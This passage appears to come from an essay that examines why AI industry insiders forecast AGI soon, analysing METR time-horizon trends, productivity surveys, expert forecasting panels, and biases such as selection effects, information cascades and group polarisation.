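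METR considers even these figures unreliable, largely because the problem the earlier participant described had grown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger. METR now thinks developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it can't say by how much. The first trial remains good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it doesn't show that current tools slow programmers down.

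A survey suggests that people might overestimate the benefit of AI if they judge it by speed. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days is much faster at that task, but without AI she might not have made one at all.

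METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Very few of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not be typical of technical workers. But speed and value are different, so it is worth asking which one Anthropic's employees meant when they estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive.

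### From a growth rate to a date

Even an accurate view of today's models doesn't supply a date for AGI. Forecasters often get one by extending a trend, most commonly METR's time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon now, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or nearly 14 times as long, which takes 3.8 doublings.

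METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, but only 89 days for models since 2024. A figure of four months is also in circulation, for instance in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice makes a difference of more than a year:

| Doubling time | From 12 hours to a working month | Date, counting from February 2026 |
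|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | about 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | about 25 months | Early 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. At 89 days per doubling, reaching a working month would take about 15 months from 5 hours but only four from 66. Smaller errors matter much less. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. At the fastest growth rate, that moves the date by only about a month.

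People who accept the fast trend can still expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes part of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on this method quickly while it was a small share of their computing budgets. Once that spending is a large share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget, so the post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Its median estimate still put AGI only three years away.

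### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for 12 hours, or that it reliably does what a person does in 12. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, T is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of 3 hours or less.

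A 50% success rate is too low for most work. If a project has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and any failure ruins the project, it succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds about a third of the time, and at 99% about 95% of the time. A model can do better if something detects its failures and lets it try again, but retrying doesn't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

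METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, since an employee who knows the project would be faster. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks carry a penalty for mistakes, that none require working with others, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

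Errors in the human times on METR's chart don't necessarily change the growth rate. If every time were twice what it should be, the true horizon would be 6 hours instead of 12, and the trend would reach a working month one doubling later, but the growth rate would be the same. It would be wrong only if the errors were proportionally larger for some tasks than for others, for example if human times were overestimated most for the longest tasks. METR can't rule this out, because in January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others.

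William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found a different unevenness. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at about 5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then may be a one-time gain from models crossing this easier range.

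Models then began to solve nearly all the test tasks, which makes their horizons hard to measure, just as you can't use an exam to rank students who all get full marks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The extrapolation to a working month starts near that limit and ends at ten times that length.

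*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

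### From better models to a different world

An AI that could do a month of programming would be a remarkable tool, but it wouldn't necessarily transform the world within a few years. Many insiders expect change that fast because they expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI.

Clark's Oxford lecture moves from observed trends to a forecast in a few steps. He expects progress to continue because performance has grown somewhat predictably with computing power and data, and because companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing facilities. He then argues that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors, which he says could happen within two years. He compares this to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself. The investment is better evidence for continued progress than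 for systems that can build their successors. More computing power may well produce a better model, but it doesn't follow that the model can do every part of the research that produced it.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace, because the other half would still take as long. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work 12-fold, the whole job goes nearly six times as fast. The 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported and METR's estimate of a doubling could therefore both be right. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the parts that are slow.

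Clark's account of Anthropic suggests what those parts may be. He says that the people who now check Claude's work often slow the systems down, and he takes this as a reason for people to step back. Stepping back works only if the systems can also do the checking, and METR's results on judgement suggest that they can't yet do all of it.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers a small test of AI's ability to improve AI. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. METR very roughly estimates that human contributors need $2,500 of labour for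 each 1%, so the same money might have bought a 4% improvement from them. The AI agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements.

The contest could understate or overstate how much AI can speed up Anthropic's research. The six competitors had a single, heavily optimised program to improve, while Anthropic has newer models and many kinds of research to apply them to. But the contest also has a clear score that a computer can check, which should suit AI well. According to Zvi, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders have to take METR's word for it. Naam, by contrast, argues that horizons on OpenAI's real work have grown much more slowly than benchmarks implied.

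Even if AI does take over the work of building better AI inside AI companies, the wider world may not change as quickly. New drugs need trials, factories take time to build, and most jobs involve other people. Faster research could shorten some of these delays, but METR's chart doesn't measure by how much.

### Steep curves and detailed stories

Psychologists have found one error that should make outsiders expect too little and another that should make some insiders expect too much.

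People consistently underestimate exponential growth. *Misperception of exponential growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) asked people to extend growing series of numbers by intuition, and in some tests two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. METR's figures show how this could happen with AI. The horizon was about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. Someone who adds another 8.4 hours every six months will expect the horizon to reach a working month in about nine years, while someone who uses the fastest doubling time will expect that in 11 months.

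This favours insiders who work with growth rates every day, but perhaps less than they think. In the same study, neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved people's intuitive answers. People can avoid the error by doing the calculation, which outsiders can do too. The experiments also don't show that AI will keep growing exponentially, because participants only had to continue a rule the experimenters had chosen, and a forecaster has to decide whether the rule will still apply.

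The second error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely, but easier to believe because it gave a reason for the break.

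Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often depend on several steps all happening. Suppose a forecast requires that horizons keep growing, that the gains carry over to real research, that AI learns to judge as well as to code, that the loop of AI improving AI doesn't run into a bottleneck, and that the results spread through the economy by 2030. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily think the chance is much higher.

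But multiplying steps can also make a forecast too low. Assigning 80% to each step as if the steps were independent ignores that success at one often makes the next more likely. There may also be other routes to the same result, such as slower automation without any explosion, and radical change is at least as likely as the most likely route to it. Skeptics' detailed forecasts, in which funding dries up, progress stalls and companies retreat, also depend on several steps.

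## Who joins the field, and how far insiders' beliefs differ from outsiders'

Staff at a frontier company may have already expected AGI soon when they applied. They could therefore be far more likely than other people to expect it, even if they had learned nothing from unreleased models and steep trends. A difference that comes from who enters or leaves a group, rather than from what people learn there, is called a selection effect.

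Suppose 1,000 people could plausibly work at a frontier company, and 100 of them expect AGI soon. If 18% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900 take jobs there, the company hires 18 people from each group. Half of the new staff then expect AGI soon, compared with a tenth of the candidates, before working there could have changed anyone's beliefs.

More generally, if a share p of candidates hold a belief, and they are r times as likely as the rest to join, the share of believers among new staff is

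pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the share is 25% when r is 3, 50% when r is 9 and 69% when r is 20. A ratio as high as nine can arise because joining takes several steps, and their effects multiply. If believers are three times as likely to apply, and three times as likely to get a job once they have applied, they are nine times as likely to join. High salaries lower r, because they also attract people who have no opinion about AGI.

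Departures can raise or lower the share of insiders who expect radical change. Suppose half of a company's staff expect it and the company hires nobody. If 20% of the believers leave each year because the work frightens them, and 10% of the doubters leave for ordinary reasons, believers make up 36% of the staff after five years. If the rates are reversed, perhaps because doubters are tired of hearing about the singularity, believers make up 64%.

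Resignations can also change how much a company's staff fear superintelligence without changing how soon they expect it. When someone like Jacob Coxon resigns, the company loses a person who both expects superintelligence soon and fears it. If enough people like him leave, the remaining staff will be more confident, on average, that things will go well. Some of those who leave go on to work on safety elsewhere, as Christiano did. Resignations can therefore leave a company's staff less worried and the safety community more worried, even if nobody changes their mind.

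Some believers may have applied because they had seen good evidence, such as how fast language models were improving. But if 18 people already held the belief when they joined, their agreement doesn't show that anything inside the company confirmed it. The cleanest test would be to ask the same people about their beliefs on their first day and again two years later, but the main surveys compare groups of people who already hold different jobs.

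### What a panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It asks panelists for forecasts every month and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

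The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the groups held identical views, chance would produce about 20. The extra 12 are hard to interpret because the same people answered many of the questions, so chance differences tend to cluster. The institute concluded that the four groups largely predict similar futures, which counts against the popular idea that economists are more skeptical of fast AI progress than AI company employees are.

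The survey provides much less evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If half of the staff at those five companies expected some event, and a quarter of everyone else did, the industry group would contain 10 people from the five companies who expected it and 14 from elsewhere, or 32%. Comparing that group with the 119 policy people, at 25%, would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Even comparing the 20 directly with the policy people would miss the difference more than 40% of the time.

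Experts often disagreed more within a field than between fields. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of LEAP's experts thought it at least 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. The public differed more from the experts. On 71% of the forecasts for 2030, the public's median implied less progress than the experts' median.

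Company leaders expected faster change than the median expert did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. That August, when somebody wrote on X that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past growth implied. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious than the other leaders and said AGI might take five to ten years.

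Part of this gap comes from comparing individuals with a median. A few leaders known for bold statements will almost always differ from the median of more than 300 people, and LEAP's boldest experts might agree with them. Leaders also choose what to say in public, whereas LEAP asked everyone the same questions.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

LEAP also described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that experts gave the scenario itself.

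The two can be very different. A panelist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario answers 23, even though she sees no chance that most of them will. Another panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, so he also answers 23. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out in November 2025. One of LEAP's forecasters had made the same mistake when describing the result, so some panelists may have misread the question when they answered it.

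The scenario only has to be the closest match, so a panelist could choose it even if AI had automated research but still wrote mediocre novels. The 23% shows that experts took very fast progress seriously in 2025, but it can't be compared directly with a company leader's forecast because the two aren't probabilities of the same event.

### Later dates, and superforecasters who caught up

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. AGI must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

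The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. They also expected AI to manage software tasks of eight hours or more, with 80% success, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. So on these questions, people chosen for their accuracy rather than for work in AI expected slightly faster progress than the experts did.

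They hadn't been a few months earlier. LEAP twice asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Selection can't explain these changes, because the averages include only people who answered both times. The superforecasters presumably changed their ratings because of publicly available information, and their average rose about twice as much as the experts'.

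### Economists and AI company staff

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They wanted to find out whether these groups disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do to the economy.

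They described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, whether or not people have adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario closest to reality. They then forecast economic growth and the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

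In the results below, scenario probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians. Karger and colleagues combined company employees with policy researchers in most of their results, so the table can't show the two groups separately.

| Group | Chance of slow scenario | Chance of rapid scenario | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Yearly growth if rapid | In the labour force in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
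| Economists | 38.6% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 38.1% | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The public gave rapid progress a higher chance than either the AI group or the economists, who were only two percentage points apart. Those two groups disagreed more about how fast the economy would grow if rapid progress happened. The economists forecast 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years, while the AI group forecast 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13.

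Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured why the experts' long-run forecasts differed. Most of the spread came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about whether it would arrive. Many economists argued that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips would slow AI down too. An engineer and an economist can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether the world will change radically soon afterwards.

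Members of the AI group disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

These results are hard to reconcile with Jasmine Sun's finding that nearly all the researchers she spoke to at frontier companies expected mass job losses within a few years. The median member of the AI group expected 61.1% of adults to be in the labour force in 2030, down only 1.5 percentage points from 2025. Sun may have met unusually worried researchers. The two groups also differ in makeup, since half of the AI group worked in policy and its industry half included staff from AI start-ups.

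The people who answered the survey may also be unusual. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, some of them duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. It paid $100 an hour and took eight hours on average. An engineer who expects superintelligence in two years might not want to spend a working day on a questionnaire, but people might also have declined for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as a product launch that week. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The team reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this, but had too few industry respondents to reweight theirs.

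### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a date later than 2045. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, though answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

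The date is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, and different definitions of AGI don't obviously explain the gap. The summit's AGI had to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. But the summit's AGI only had to be feasible, while LEAP's has to be on sale and convince most of a panel.

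Selection must explain some of the difference. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to spend a career preventing the disasters it might cause. Researchers who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and attend different meetings. If 5% of all AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more, and those researchers were 20 times as likely as the rest to attend such a summit, they would make up about half of the attendees.

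One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then gave them memos by some of the best-known proponents of those ideas before polling them. Someone on the organisers' side replied that many people had probably answered before reading much. That reply addresses only the memos, and the organisers themselves warned that the sample probably leaned towards people already convinced of the risks.

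Outsiders can select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience presumably had no special access to unreleased models, but they had chosen to attend. Two years of progress in AI and the differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

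### Researchers who publish on AI

The 2023 answers come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that tried harder to avoid this problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Most published researchers don't work at frontier companies, so the survey shows roughly what people believe when they understand the technology but have no early access to it.

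Only 15% of those contacted responded. If a tenth of AI researchers expected AGI soon and were twice as likely as the others to reply, they would make up 18% of respondents. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. They then compared response rates across groups and found them mostly similar. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which suggests that enthusiasts and activists weren't greatly overrepresented. These checks make a large bias less likely, but the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

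The wording of the questions had a larger visible effect. Half of the participants estimated the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half estimated when that chance would reach given levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Comparisons between a company leader's date and the survey's median of 2047 are therefore uncertain, because a different question format could have moved that median by many years.

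Samuel Marks wrote that concern among staff at AI developers generally rises with seniority, but among published researchers seniority made little difference to the probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome. Researchers who had thought more about the risks did give higher probabilities, though it is unclear whether the thinking led to the worry or the worry led to the thinking. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, a difference that early access is unlikely to explain.

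Opinion also changed quickly within the same population of researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The later survey covered four more venues, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. ChatGPT was released to the public between the two surveys.

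Worry about AI doing AI research may also extend well beyond the most alarmed insiders. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They mostly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems to themselves. If that happens, outsiders will see less of the kind of evidence that changed their views in 2023.

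### Which insiders hold the distinctive beliefs

The surveys give very different dates for milestones that sound alike:

| Group | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |
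| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could beat people at every task | 2047 |

The evidence that insiders expect AGI unusually early is strongest for safety leaders, who gave early dates in a survey, and for several company leaders, who gave them in public. It is weak for ordinary staff. No survey has found that they expect AGI much sooner than economists or policy researchers do, but LEAP included too few employees of frontier companies to detect a difference, and Karger and colleagues grouped company staff with policy researchers. Sun's interviews suggest that a difference exists. How well the evidence supports the claim that "AI insiders" expect AGI by 2030 therefore depends on whether the claim is about a few executives, a few dozen safety specialists or the thousands of people who work at the companies.

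High estimates of the chance of catastrophe seem to be linked more to a career in preventing it than to technical knowledge of AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median forecast was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. The 25% from the safety summit isn't directly comparable, because it also covers permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI. Some people inside the companies share the fear. Hubinger is one of them, but he leads alignment research and so also belongs to the safety community.

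All these answers predate METR's report on Anthropic, which may since have moved economists and superforecasters as well as insiders.

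## How colleagues, pay and status reinforce the belief

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date. She then hears of a test result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as it is otherwise, so her probability should rise to 25%. If she hears of the result from five colleagues in one week, her probability should still rise only to 25%, because there was only one test. But if she treats each conversation as fresh evidence, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by three five times, which makes them 243 to 9, and her probability reaches 96%.

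Colleagues who repeat a piece of evidence can add something if they have checked it. Suppose four of the five examined the test themselves, and each one's agreement is 1.2 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. Her probability should then be about 41%, still far below 96%.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied this mistake in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants earned money for estimating an unknown number with the help of four computers, which had each made an estimate. In one version, participants saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining the first computer's estimate with one of the others. Some worked out the four original estimates from these figures, but many took the figures more or less at face value. Averaging them gives the first computer's estimate five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

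People who follow AI closely can easily make the same mistake. They might, for example, count Davidson's new forecast and the AI Futures Project's as separate reasons to expect AGI soon, when both drew on METR's report.

### Following other people's choices

Even people who reason perfectly, and so avoid double counting, can all come to agree on the basis of very little evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens. In an informational cascade, a person who has seen what others did is best off copying them, whatever her own information suggests.

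In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each has a private hint that is right more than half the time. They can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to leave a university for a frontier company, and each wants to leave only if AGI is near. Each gets a private hint about this, which is right two-thirds of the time. Mei gets a hint that AGI is near, so she joins. Omar sees her go, also gets a hint that AGI is near, and joins too. Tess gets a hint that AGI is far off. But she can tell that Mei's hint was favourable and that Omar's probably was, and after weighing them against her own she still puts the chance that AGI is near at 56%, so she joins. She would have joined with either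 hint, so the next person learns nothing from her choice, and everyone after her faces the same decision she did.

An outsider who watches Mei and Omar join should put the chance at 71%, and she should not change that estimate if she then watches a hundred more people follow them.

In this example, the cascade goes the wrong way 29% of the time. If 15 people had shared their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 9% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when hints are barely better than chance, a cascade starts within the first ten people more than 99.9% of the time.

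Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tried this with students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and a dark one, and another held two dark balls and a light one. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each student drew a ball in private, announced which urn she thought it came from, and earned money if she was right. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

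AI careers resemble the model in that an engineer who sees three people she respects leave universities for Anthropic doesn't see the internal results that persuaded them, or learn whether there were any. The choices she hears about are also an unrepresentative sample. Alberto Romero, in a commentary on Jacob Coxon's resignation, points out that the news follows people who move between AI companies, as Andrej Karpathy did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. People who leave the industry altogether are less newsworthy.

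The cascade model fits stated forecasts less well than decisions to join a company. A colleague who says "60%, mostly because of the coding results" reveals much more of her evidence than a yes-or-no decision does. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what everyone does. Staff can often see one another's results, so a cascade is more likely among people deciding whether to join a company than among those already there.

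Cascades also break easily. Everyone in a cascade can work out that it is based on a few hints, so a modest piece of public evidence can reverse it. Conformity is much harder to change when it comes from a wish to fit in or a fear of punishment.

### Talking to people who already agree

Discussion brings out evidence that would stay hidden in a cascade, but it can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated it with French school students in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). The students began with a favourable view of Charles de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans. After discussing both in small groups and agreeing on ratings, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less, and they largely kept these views when they answered alone again.

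*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports something similar among adults. They gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, mostly left-wing Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups moved to the left, the Colorado Springs groups moved to the right, and members of each group disagreed with one another less than before.

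Colleagues reinforce the belief partly because people in a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side. People also compare themselves with the group and don't want to seem less committed than everyone else.

A group can have good reason to become more extreme. Suppose three people each think a claim is 50% likely, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 60%. When they share their evidence, they should all move to 77%. If all three had read the same report, they should stay at 60%. French teenagers probably had little private evidence about de Gaulle, so discussion gave them little reason to change their minds.

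Romero divides the staff of AI companies into people who build superhuman AI because they fear what would happen without them and people who can think of nothing they would rather do. The two groups disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but both think it is coming soon. If polarisation applies here, talking to each other should strengthen that shared belief. A team that assumes AGI by 2030 and often argues about whether it will be safe could start to expect it closer to 2028 without anyone giving a reason for the earlier date.

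Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that many AI researchers she knows in San Francisco are excited about a universal basic income and endless leisure. Polls suggest that most Americans want to work, and Sun says many don't want to live forever. She thinks researchers don't notice this because they live in very insular communities.

The surveys provide less support for strong polarisation. In the study by Karger and colleagues, members of the AI group disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress, although probably few of them had worked at frontier companies. Debate also does not always change minds. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the two sides still disagreed after months of debate.

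### What earns respect

According to Sun, the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley is now "doomer", meaning a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Founders gain status by building something disruptive and saying so loudly. She mentions Mechanize, a start-up that talks of automating all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". She worries that impressionable young people will avoid careful work because it looks timid, though technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers.

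This pressure discourages people from sounding afraid, but not from saying that AI will change everything soon. A founder who promises to replace all human labour expects at least as much change as most safety researchers do. So an ambitious engineer has a reason to predict rapid change and keep quiet about the danger. This would help explain Coxon's report that executives express fear mainly in private.

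A safety organisation may reward the belief that AGI is near and dangerous. If a researcher there says that AGI is 40 years away and probably harmless, her colleagues may wonder why she took the job.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it. MacKenzie, who had earlier studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, drew a curve of how uncertain people are at different distances from the work. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, because they have seen how messy the experiments are. It falls to a trough among committed users one step away, who see mainly the results, and rises again among critics and supporters of rival technologies.

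Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, found much of this pattern in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. The researchers closest to the work were the most aware of what could go wrong, but scientists also made confident promises in public when they needed investment. Brown and Michael explain this by saying that one person can be both the researcher who has doubts and the entrepreneur who uses the research to raise money.

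For AI, the trough implies that engineers who train and test models should be less sure of radical change than executives, investors and keen customers. Some of the evidence fits. Developers in METR's 2025 trial forecast smaller time savings from AI than economists and machine-learning experts did. In METR's later survey, its own staff, who measure AI for a living, reported the smallest gains. The false claim about the Erdős problems also came from a manager.

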